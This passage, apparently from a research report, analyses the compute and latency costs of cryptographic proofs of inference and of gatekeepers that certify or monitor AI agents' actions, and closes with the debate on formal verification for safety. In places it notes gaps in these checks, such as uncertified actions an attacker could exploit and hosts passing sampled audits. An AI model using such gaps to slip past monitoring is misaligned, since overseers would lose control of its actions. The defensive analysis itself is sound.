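The prover writes the model's computation as equations between whole numbers, usually modulo a large prime. It then combines commitment, sumcheck and lookup techniques.

A *commitment* fixes a large amount of data with a short fingerprint. The prover cuts the data into pieces and uses a hash function to turn each piece into a fingerprint. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, and publishes it. Nobody knows how to find different data with the same fingerprint, so the prover can't change the data afterwards. It can still *open* the commitment by proving what a particular part of the data contains. Proof systems encode the data so that the prover can also prove the values of certain weighted sums over all of it.

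*Sumcheck* proves a long sum without making the checker add it up. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and every entry in the result is a sum of products. Suppose the prover has committed to the lists (2, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 4, 2, 3) and claims that 2×1 + 1×4 + 3×2 + 1×3 = 15. The proof goes as follows:

1. The prover matches the first half of each list with the second half and draws a straight line through each pair, with the first number at t = 0 and the second at t = 1. The first list becomes 2 + t and 1, and the second becomes 1 + t and 4 − t.
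2. It multiplies matching lines, adds the products and sends the result, g(t) = (2 + t)(1 + t) + (4 − t) = t² + 2t + 6.
3. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 9 = 15. It then picks a random t, for example 5, and computes g(5) = 41.
4. At t = 5, the lists are (7, 1) and (6, −1), half as long as before. The prover now has to show that their products add up to 41.
5. In the second round, the prover sends h(s) = (7 − 6s)(6 − 7s). The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 42 − 1 = 41, picks s = 2 and computes h(2) = 40.
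6. Each list has shrunk to a single number, −5 and −8, whose product is 40. The prover opens the commitments to show that these numbers follow from the original lists.

If the sum were not 15, the prover would have to send a wrong g to pass the third step. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at at most two points, so if the checker chooses t from billions of values, the next claim is almost certainly false too. The error carries through to the last step, where the checker catches it using the commitments. Each round halves the lists, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. The prover and checker don't need to exchange messages, because the prover can derive the random choices from a hash of everything it has sent so far.

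A *lookup* handles functions such as exponentials, which are awkward to express with sums and products. The prover and checker agree on a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table.

### Why proving takes longer than running the model

Graphics processors are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers quickly, but proof systems calculate with numbers of 31 to 256 bits. Multiplying two 256-bit numbers takes many smaller multiplications.

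The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, as well as the weights and the answer. For a 32-billion-parameter model and a text of 16,384 tokens, *Sable* commits to about 600 billion intermediate values, about 18 times the number of weights, and performs about 720 billion lookups. An ordinary run discards most of these values right after using them, but the prover has to encode and hash them all, and either store or recompute them.

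Faster hardware for one step has a limited effect on total proving time. Xia and colleagues describe a system that made sumcheck about eight times as fast but the whole proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast, because commitments then took most of the time. In their own measurements, the slowest step varied with the proof system and the length of the text.

Checking is much faster because the checker processes only the short messages from each round and a few openings. It usually takes from milliseconds to a few seconds, though Sable's large proofs take longer.

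### From 18 days to 13 minutes

Xia and colleagues collected costs that developers reported for their own systems. The table shows three of these systems, with average costs per token. The systems aim to provide zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing about the weights or other private data beyond the claim being proved.

| System | Model | Reported speed | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
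| zkLLM, one graphics processor | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 seconds |
| DeepProve, processor without graphics card | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | up to 174 tokens per minute | 0.34 seconds |
| DeepProve, processor without graphics card | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | up to 86 tokens per minute | 0.70 seconds |
| Attestable, one graphics processor | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second | 0.019 seconds |

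One proof can cover a whole reply, even though a language model runs once for each token it writes. Once the reply is complete, the prover can feed the full text through the model in a single pass. The model computes its prediction at each position from the earlier tokens alone, so one proof can show that every token in the reply follows from the text before it. DeepProve proves whole replies this way. At zkLLM's speed, such a proof takes about 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. If every token needed its own 803-second proof, a 2,000-token reply would take 18.6 days to prove.

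The lower figure is only an average, since even the first token has to wait for the whole proof. A short tool call isn't necessarily quick to prove either, because the proof has to cover the whole context the model read before making the call. When Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on a graphics processor, proving 64 tokens took 270 seconds and proving 1,024 tokens took 1,278 seconds, less than five times as long for 16 times as many tokens.

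Developers reported that proving a computation took 10 to 1,000 times as long as running it. Xia and colleagues measured a factor of 249 to 341 for one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model in zkLLM. The factor reached 11,100 for one step of fine-tuning, in which a model learns from new data.

They also tested two of the reported speeds. DeepProve proved 57 tokens a minute in a setting where its developers had reported 64. With the public version of zkLLM, proving a full pass of the seven-billion-parameter model would take about 25 minutes, almost twice the time reported for the 13-billion-parameter model. The code, hardware and model all differed, so this doesn't refute the original figure, but it shows how much proving time depends on the setup.

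The fastest result in the table is Attestable's own claim, and in August 2026 outsiders had no way to repeat the test. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company calls its benchmarks "alpha results" and has not named its proof system, published a security analysis or stated how much memory the prover needs. The speed is plausible, since Sable's public code proves a similarly large model at 41 tokens per second on a text of the same length. But Sable doesn't hide the model's weights, and without a published method, outsiders can't tell whether Attestable's proofs hide them securely.

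### Sable: seconds per thousand tokens

*Sable* gives its cost as 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32.5 billion parameters. Multiplying by the number of parameters gives roughly 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token, or 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens. The measurements behind these figures come from one graphics processor:

| Text in one proof | Proving time | Per 1,000 tokens | Checking time | Proof size |
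|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 22.6 seconds | 18.8 seconds | 135 MiB |
| Four texts of 4,096 tokens | 253 seconds | 15.4 seconds | 26.8 seconds | 239 MiB |
| One text of 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | 24.3 seconds | 40.2 seconds | 346 MiB |

Combining four texts saves work because they share the part of the proof that concerns the weights. At $2.50 per hour for the processor, the first proof costs 6.4 cents. The model took 1.86 seconds to read the prompt and write 16 tokens. An agent that had to present that proof before acting would then wait about 111 seconds for proving and checking.

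The cost per parameter used is not the same for every kind of model. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token, but a proof for 4,096 tokens still took 84.7 seconds, just 8% less than for Qwen2.5-32B. This is partly because the prover must commit to all the weights, including those the model doesn't use for a given token.

Sable also requires the host to run a special version of the model that uses only whole numbers and specifies exactly how to round at each step. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which the processor adds them. This order can change with the number of requests the server handles at once. Even an honest host may therefore get different tokens from two runs of the same prompt, and one different token changes the rest of the reply.

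This version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a test text. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. The loss on the exam is small, but safety tests of the original model don't automatically apply to a version that often produces different words, so a company that relies on such proofs should test the whole-number version directly.

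Because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, each one reveals a little about the weights, and roughly 19,000 would be enough to reconstruct them completely. The system is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. *Sable* reports that FlashProve takes 223 seconds to prove 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each, or about 110 tokens per second, with a model of 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are active for each token. By default, each proof certifies only the one token that follows the text, so each certified token takes about nine seconds. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

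### FlashProve-Next: checking random parts

Instead of proving the whole computation, a prover can prove randomly chosen parts of it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a single-author preprint, applies this idea to companies that keep their weights secret and want to serve their models without changes. The method has four steps:

1. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden instructions and sampling rule, and to the rounding error it allows for each operation.
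2. The model answers as usual, in floating-point arithmetic, while the server records intermediate values.
3. After the reply, the prover commits to this record. A hash of the commitment selects random parts of the computation, with expensive parts more likely to come up.
4. For each selected part, the prover shows that the recorded output is within the allowed error of a fresh calculation from the recorded input. The proof hides the weights and the intermediate values.

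The method draws 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in total. If at least half of the computation is wrong, each sample has at least a 50% chance of hitting a wrong part, so the chance that 105 samples all miss is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A dishonest company could keep changing its commitment slightly until the samples miss the wrong parts, but even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be at most 2⁻⁴¹, less than one in a trillion. If the random choices come from an outside source, the company gets fewer attempts. Song allows for 2³⁰ in that case, and 51 samples per group keep the chance of success below one in a million.

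A company that skips 49% of the computation in every reply can still pass every time. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song argues that the default threshold catches the usual ways of saving money, since switching to a cheaper model, for example, makes every part of the computation wrong. He excludes more contrived cheating, such as a method that by his estimate could save about 70% of the work of reading a prompt while only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong.

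Sampling hasn't yet made these proofs fast. With 153 samples, a proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Sable needs less time to prove 16,384 tokens from a model more than 50 times as large, though it doesn't hide the weights. Song also reports a 1.49-second proof for a model with 30 billion parameters, but with public weights. Checking an 8 MiB proof takes 10 milliseconds.

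The limits on rounding error can also cause false blocks. Song tested about 3.8 million honest calculations from five models on one type of processor and found none outside the limits. But with a default setting of PyTorch, a common software library for AI, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two operations in Qwen3-0.6B fell outside them. An honest company that overlooked this setting could not prove many of its replies, and a gatekeeper that required a proof would block them.

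### Cheaper evidence and what it asks people to trust

If the checker has the weights, it can run the model again. The server in *Sable* takes 1.3 seconds to read 4,096 tokens, while the proof takes 92.5 seconds to produce and 18.8 seconds to check. The proof is useful mainly to people who lack a suitable graphics processor or want to convince many others.

Rerunning an ordinary floating-point model gives slightly different numbers, so this comparison has to be statistical. With TOPLOC, the host sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values, and the checker tests whether its own values are close enough. DiFR reruns the model with the same random seed and compares the results. Song notes that such methods work when the checker has the weights, the full context and the seed, which customers of a closed model never have. They would have to trust an auditor who gets this access from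 the company.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the source of the 388-second measurement for zkLLM, also presents a method that takes only milliseconds. The host commits to its intermediate values and opens a few randomly chosen paths through them. The guarantee is weaker than zkLLM's because the method relies on statistical differences between models, and a single check may miss a substitution. Repeated checks make detection more likely, so the method suits a host that sends many replies and would be penalized if caught.

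*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds on methods that let a host run a model without seeing the customer's prompt. Its two protocols use this secrecy to verify the computation. This adds little overhead for customers who already use private inference, but others would also incur the overhead of the privacy method itself.

Customers can also send the same request to several hosts, compare the answers, and use a procedure to settle disputes. This requires at least one honest host, and honest hosts' calculations must match exactly.

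Trusted hardware avoids most of the proving work. The chip measures which software it has loaded, runs it in a protected area and signs a statement about it. Xia and colleagues describe this as fast, but the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. Nvidia's guarantee for its H100 processor also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze. This exclusion matters because a dishonest host may own the machine and have unlimited access to it.

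A *web proof* certifies only that a particular website sent a particular message over an encrypted connection. An agent could use one to show a bank that a reply came from a well-known AI company, but the bank would still have to take the company's word for which model wrote it. Ordinary server logs have the same weakness, since they can show that somebody called a model but not which weights produced the reply.

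Finally, the host can commit to every computation and prove only some of them. Xia and colleagues recommend research on this approach because committing takes much less computation than proving. If an auditor demanded proofs for a random 1% of replies, Sable's 92.5 seconds would average less than a second per reply, plus the time needed for the commitments. The audit would have about a 95% chance of catching a host that substituted another model in 300 replies. But if those replies were instructions to make payments, nearly all of the money would have gone out without a proof.

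## When the overhead is tolerable

The table compares the seven cases, with typical measurements where they exist. The times come from very different machines, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Case | What the certificate establishes | Generation time | Checking time | Deadline | Fallback | Actions per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | A controller keeps risk below a limit | No published figure | No published figure | Before deployment | Keep existing operations | All, until the controller or world model changes |
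| Packet filter, 1996 | A program uses memory safely | 5–10 seconds | 1–2 ms | When the program loads | Run it with run-time checks | Every packet, often millions |
| Vehicle | A safe plan remains after the next command | 1–11 ms, including the check | About 2 ms for seven robots | 50 ms to 2 seconds | Follow the stored plan | One command |
| Image classifier | No small change to the image alters the answer | 110 seconds | About as long | Set by the application | Abstain | Usually one image |
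| Agent's tool call | The call obeys written rules | Close to zero | 1–3 ms, or up to 100 ms in Lean | Rarely fixed, but a user may be waiting | Refuse and explain | One call |
| Proof by a language model | For example, a controller avoids unsafe states | 2.5 seconds to 4 minutes, including the check | Not measured separately | Often hours | Keep the old version | All, until the program changes |
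| Proof of inference (Sable) | A particular model produced the output | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 seconds | Set by the use of the output | Withhold the output | One text, or a batch |

Certifying each vehicle action or tool call takes only milliseconds because the certificate doesn't depend on how the AI system reached its decision. A vehicle's checker needs the plan and a model of the car, and a tool call's checker needs the arguments and a few facts. Certificates for image classifiers and proofs of inference concern the neural network itself. They take minutes because the prover has to run the network thousands of times or account for every intermediate value.

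Taking minutes or even days to find a certificate for a packet filter or a whole controller can be tolerable, because the certificate covers everything the program does until somebody changes it.

How much a late certificate matters also depends on whether the system has a fallback. A packet filter without a proof can run under BPF at about a tenth of the speed, and a car can follow its stored plan. But an agent that isn't allowed to make a payment can only tell the user that it can't make it.

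### The break-even point

Suppose an action causes harm with probability q, and the harm costs L. Without a gatekeeper, the expected loss is qL. If the gatekeeper prevents a share r of the harm, the expected loss falls to (1 − r)qL, so the certificate saves qrL on average. It is worth having if

q × r × L > K + D + B.

K is the cost of the certificate, including its share of the work on the specification. D is the cost of the delay. B is the average cost of false blocks per action, which is the share of actions the gatekeeper wrongly refuses times the value lost with each refusal.

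For example, an agent makes payments, and one in 10,000 would do harm. The gatekeeper prevents 90% of this harm. Each certificate takes 5 cents of computing, and the delay costs 15 cents. The gatekeeper also wrongly refuses 1% of payments, and sorting out each refusal costs $50 of somebody's time, or 50 cents per payment on average. The total is $0.70, so certification pays if

L > 0.70 / (0.0001 × 0.9), or about $7,800.

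This gatekeeper would cost more than it saves on $50 payments, but it would be well worth using if a single mistake could cost $1 million. A faster prover would help only a little, because even if certificates were free and instant, the false blocks mean that L would still have to exceed about $5,600 for the gatekeeper to be worth using.

An experiment by Koomullil shows how much the rate of false blocks can vary between methods. One method splits an answer into separate claims, compares them with the documents the model retrieved, and refuses the answer if the documents contradict too much of it. On a public set of questions, it caught every contradiction Koomullil inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. A simpler method, based on text similarity, had to block at least 26.6% of acceptable answers to catch every contradiction. If each false block costs $5, B is 32 cents per answer with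 the first method and at least $1.33 with the second.

Koomullil also proposes releasing the part of an answer that passes and recording what was left out, which keeps some of the value that a complete refusal would lose. The user must then notice that the answer is incomplete.

As a rule of thumb, the preprint suggests using such certificates when the cost of an error per call is more than roughly ten times the cost of verification. It lists legal research, clinical decisions and agents with irreversible effects as suitable uses, and excludes creative writing. "The cost of an error per call" could mean either the loss when an error happens or the average loss across all calls. Under the first reading, the rule would justify a 70-cent certificate for a possible loss of $7, but with r at 0.9, the certificate is worthwhile only if more than one action in nine would otherwise cause harm. If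 only one action in 10,000 would, the loss has to be about 11,000 times the cost of the certificate.

If it means the *expected* loss per call, qL, the rule is cautious, because the expected loss would have to reach $7. In the example, that requires an L of $70,000, nine times the break-even value. That margin may be sensible, since nobody knows q and r exactly.

The inequality also assumes that whoever pays for the certificate bears the full loss. A company that would pay only a tenth of the damage from a bad action has no financial reason to certify until L exceeds about $78,000, even though certification has a net benefit overall once L exceeds $7,800. And q is hard to estimate if an attacker chooses the actions. A rate measured on ordinary days is a poor estimate for a day when someone has found a way to make the agent misbehave repeatedly.

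### Certifying the actions of 30,000 agents

A check that takes little compute for one action can require a lot of hardware when many agents work at once. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures about its own agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. All their actions go through a monitor before execution, usually within seconds. The monitor doesn't require certificates, but its use shows that a company can tolerate a delay before every action in a large fleet.

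Assuming each agent acts every ten seconds, the fleet would produce 3,000 actions a second. The number of processors it keeps busy is that rate times the processing time per action.

| Processing time per action | Processors at 3,000 actions a second | Processors at 373 actions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds, a simple rule | 15 | 2 |
| 1.2 seconds, a language-model judge | 3,600 | about 450 |
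| 60 seconds, a short proof search | 180,000 | about 22,000 |

The last column uses another of Anthropic's figures. Mint reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, an average of at least 373 a second. If each decision is one action and the billion came from these agents, each agent acted about once every 80 seconds. The average load would then be an eighth of the assumed one, though the load may be much higher at busy times.

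At $2.50 per processor-hour, 60 seconds of processing costs about 4 cents. That is little for one payment, but 180,000 processors would cost $450,000 an hour. The fleet needs that many only if the agents keep up their pace while the proofs are running. If each agent waits 60 seconds for its certificate and then takes ten seconds to choose its next action, it acts once every 70 seconds. The fleet then needs about 25,700 processors but does only a seventh of the work.

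The monitor blocked one decision in 47,000. If every blocked action would have caused harm, and a certificate would have prevented exactly the same harm, then qr is 1/47,000, and a certificate costing $0.70 in total pays for itself only if the average harm exceeds $32,900. At that price, certifying a billion actions a month would cost $700 million a month. But the blocking rate is a poor estimate of q, since some blocked actions may have been harmless and some harmful ones may have passed.

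### Waiting in a queue

An operator with exactly 15 processors for the simple rule would soon fall behind, because actions arrive at uneven intervals and a processor can't make up idle time later, when several actions arrive together.

Take a single processor that can check ten actions a second, so that a check takes 0.1 seconds on average. Eight actions a second arrive at random, and the length of the checks also varies at random. (The calculation assumes an exponential distribution, in which short checks are common and long ones rare.) Let W be the average time from an action's arrival to the end of its check. Since eight actions arrive each second and each stays for W seconds, there are 8W actions in the system on average. A new arrival has to wait for all of them and then for its own check:

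W = 0.1 × 8W + 0.1, which gives W = 0.5 seconds.

At eight arrivals a second, a check of 0.1 seconds delays the average action by half a second, even though the processor is idle a fifth of the time. The average delay rises to one second at nine arrivals a second and ten seconds at 9.9. At ten or more, the queue grows without limit.

Some delays would also be much longer than the half-second average, and about 14% of actions would miss a one-second deadline. If every check took exactly 0.1 seconds, the average delay would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds, so a checker with predictable running times is valuable even if its average running time is no shorter.

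Retries add to the queue. If only 60% of proof attempts succeed and the prover tries again after each failure, eight actions a second require about 13.3 attempts a second, more than the processor can handle. The prover must then drop some actions, or the operator must buy more hardware.

Large fleets need proportionally less spare capacity, because random peaks and lulls partly cancel out. A common rule of thumb is to add spare capacity in proportion to the square root of the load. Adding one square root means about four more processors (26%) for a load that keeps 15 busy, and 60 more (less than 2%) for a load that keeps 3,600 busy. But the rule assumes that agents act independently, so it doesn't hold if 30,000 agents all react to the same software failure and send their requests together.

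### Ways to reduce the cost

The most obvious way to reduce the overhead is to certify only irreversible actions. If these make up 2% of the fleet's actions, 60-second proofs occupy 3,600 processors instead of 180,000. The other actions can run immediately and be checked afterwards. Anthropic has a system that checks agents' actions in this way. Mint reports that the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of them go to human reviewers.

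Certifying only irreversible actions requires the gatekeeper to recognise them reliably, which can be difficult. Deleting a file is reversible only if there is a backup. Several harmless steps can also add up to something irreversible, for instance if an agent copies confidential data into a draft and a scheduled program later publishes it. And an attacker who knows which actions run without a certificate will look for ways to cause harm with them.

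A *cascade* checks every action with a fast method and uses a slow one only where necessary. If the fast check takes 5 milliseconds and 3% of actions go on to a 1.2-second check, the average is 0.041 seconds, and the fleet needs about 123 processors instead of 3,600. AI companies already rely on such savings. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. They added 23.7% to the compute for running the model in the company's evaluation, while Anthropic puts the overhead of their 2026 successor at roughly 1%, according to *Exstill* (2026). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains that much of the saving comes from a probe, which reads the model's internal activations and determines which conversations need a larger classifier.

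These figures indicate roughly how much overhead developers accept for a filter without a formal guarantee. Sable's proof took about 50 times as long as the model needed to read the prompt and write 16 tokens, which is far outside this range.

Whether a cascade keeps its safety guarantee depends on which stages can approve an action. If a statistical filter can approve actions alone, the gatekeeper has no certificate for most of what it lets through, even with a strict proof for the other 3%. Sun's proposal for Linux keeps the guarantee because both of its stages aim to accept only safe programs. A fast filter that can only reject actions also preserves the guarantee, but it saves time only on actions that would have failed anyway.

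Batching makes early requests wait. If the certificate must show that every action in the batch meets the specification, a single violation also makes the whole batch impossible to certify. With 100 actions, each with a 1% chance of violating the specification, this happens to 63% of batches, and the prover then has to split the batch and start again.

Precomputation does the certification work before the agent needs to act. It suits actions that follow a known pattern, such as payments below a limit or manoeuvres from a fixed list. If stored certificates covered 90% of the fleet's actions, only 300 a second would need a new proof, and at 60 seconds per proof these would occupy 18,000 processors. In exchange, the operator must give the agent less freedom or use a more cautious rule, and the gatekeeper must detect in time any change in the situation that invalidates a stored certificate.

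The prover can also work while the agent continues with something reversible. Suppose an agent rewrites a billing program in ten-minute stages, and the proof for each stage takes eight minutes. If the agent waits for every proof, it is idle almost half the time. If it works on the next stage in a private copy, it waits only for the last proof, before the new program goes into use. When a proof fails, the agent loses up to eight minutes of later work, which averages up to 0.4 minutes per stage if 5% of proofs fail.

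This method doesn't reduce compute, and the discarded work increases it slightly. It also works only if nothing leaves the private copy. An agent that tests its new billing program by sending a real invoice has acted before the proof is finished. An agent that must take a single urgent action, such as responding to a power failure, may have no reversible work to do while it waits for the proof.

### Cheap proofs and the problem of describing harm

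In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro are optimistic about the overhead. They would leave the search for proofs to AI. To address the worry about slow checking, they suggest that an operating system could cache a record of the proofs it has already checked, so it would have to check each piece of code only the first time it runs.

The case for caching certificates is convincing for software that many people run repeatedly, and the packet filters of 1996 already worked in much the same way. A cache is of little use for an agent that proposes something new each time, because it contains no proof of the new action. It also saves only checking time, and in most of the slow cases finding the certificate takes longer than checking it. Checking can be slow too, even when a proof exists. The Pythagorean triples proof took 16,000 processor-hours to check.

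Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), raises a different objection. He accepts that AI will probably make proofs easier to find, but doubts that those proofs will establish what people care about. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

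In terms of the break-even inequality, Dickson argues that r, the share of harm a certificate can prevent, is small. If r is only 20%, L has to exceed about $35,000 in the payment example instead of $7,800. Even a free and instant prover would only lower this to $25,000.

For the threats that worry him most, he thinks r is close to zero because nobody can write the necessary world model. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers also lack the measurements needed to start such a simulation. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the result took up 1.4 petabytes.

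One critic of Dickson's post finds its case against Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims somewhat reasonable, but says it wrongly treats the approach of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* as essentially the same. The critic points to the goal of building machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which is much narrower than proving that a DNA sequence is harmless. The reply is fair, because a program could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences before synthesis, without simulating a body. But this check protects only against what is on the list. It would miss a new pathogen designed with AI, which is the case Dickson finds most alarming, and the narrow claim takes little computation to certify partly because it leaves that case out.

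Omohundro replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems so that proofs about them are possible, instead of trying to prove things about existing systems. Bridges, his main example, rarely collapse even though nobody simulates their every atom, because engineers follow rules based on long experience and know when those rules apply. If somebody writes the rules in Lean, the claim that a particular design obeys them becomes a theorem. An AI system could then supply the design and the proof together, and trusted systems could check the proof "cheaply and reliably".

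He also points out that you can prove something about the future without simulating it. A weight on an ideal spring can never have more energy than it started with, so you can limit how far it will swing without calculating its path. The Lyapunov and barrier functions in LLM2Cert use the same kind of shortcut, and they show that a proof about unlimited time can be short if the equations are simple enough.

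Another commenter in the same discussion thinks formal methods can show that a program does what its owner wants, but not that it harms nothing else. Suppose a program sends a series of ordinary requests to an online database, and the series triggers an unknown bug. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might affect, including bugs nobody has found. The commenter sees no way to state such a requirement, let alone prove it.

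This seems to be the strongest of the objections for agents, because much of their work consists of ordinary requests to other people's systems. Omohundro's bridge avoids the problem because it has a fixed place and a limited set of loads. A rule can limit an agent in a similar way, for example by letting it contact only five named servers. The certificate is then easy to check, but the agent can't do any task that needs a sixth server, and its requests to the five could still be harmful.

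Events since 2024 partly support both sides. Omohundro expected language models to prove theorems as well as a doctoral student by 2026, and he thought this would make many safety applications possible. The proofs about compilers and the Signal protocol suggest that he was broadly right about the search for proofs. But Dickson predicted that AI would help less with models and specifications than with proofs, and the Signal team spent most of its effort on specifications. Neither project had to describe a human body or an unknown database.

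Dickson's last objection is that users can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine they are using. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser can't easily check that its circuits match those in the proof, and a customer of an online chatbot can't tell which system is answering. He concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspections. Cryptographic proofs of inference now partly solve this problem for chatbots without an inspection, but they can't show that a sensor, a lock or a synthesiser matches its description. Where inspections are necessary, their cost should be added to the cost of the proof on the right-hand side of the inequality.

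The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Dickson expects proofs about approximate models, found and checked on board while the vehicle is moving, to make cars and drones safer. Omohundro says in the discussion that he aims to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, for instance by making sure that hardware can't leak its keys. He doesn't claim that anyone could prove in detail how an intelligent system will behave.

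They still leave open whether anyone would choose a system restricted to what it can prove. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, but calls it "uncompetitive" as a replacement for generally capable AI. Dalrymple's plan allows for this disadvantage, with developers accepting a large temporary loss of value on the condition that their rivals do too. If its rivals don't, a developer will probably use certificates only where the break-even inequality holds for its own losses, which favours short rules on payments and deletions over long proofs about everything an agent does.
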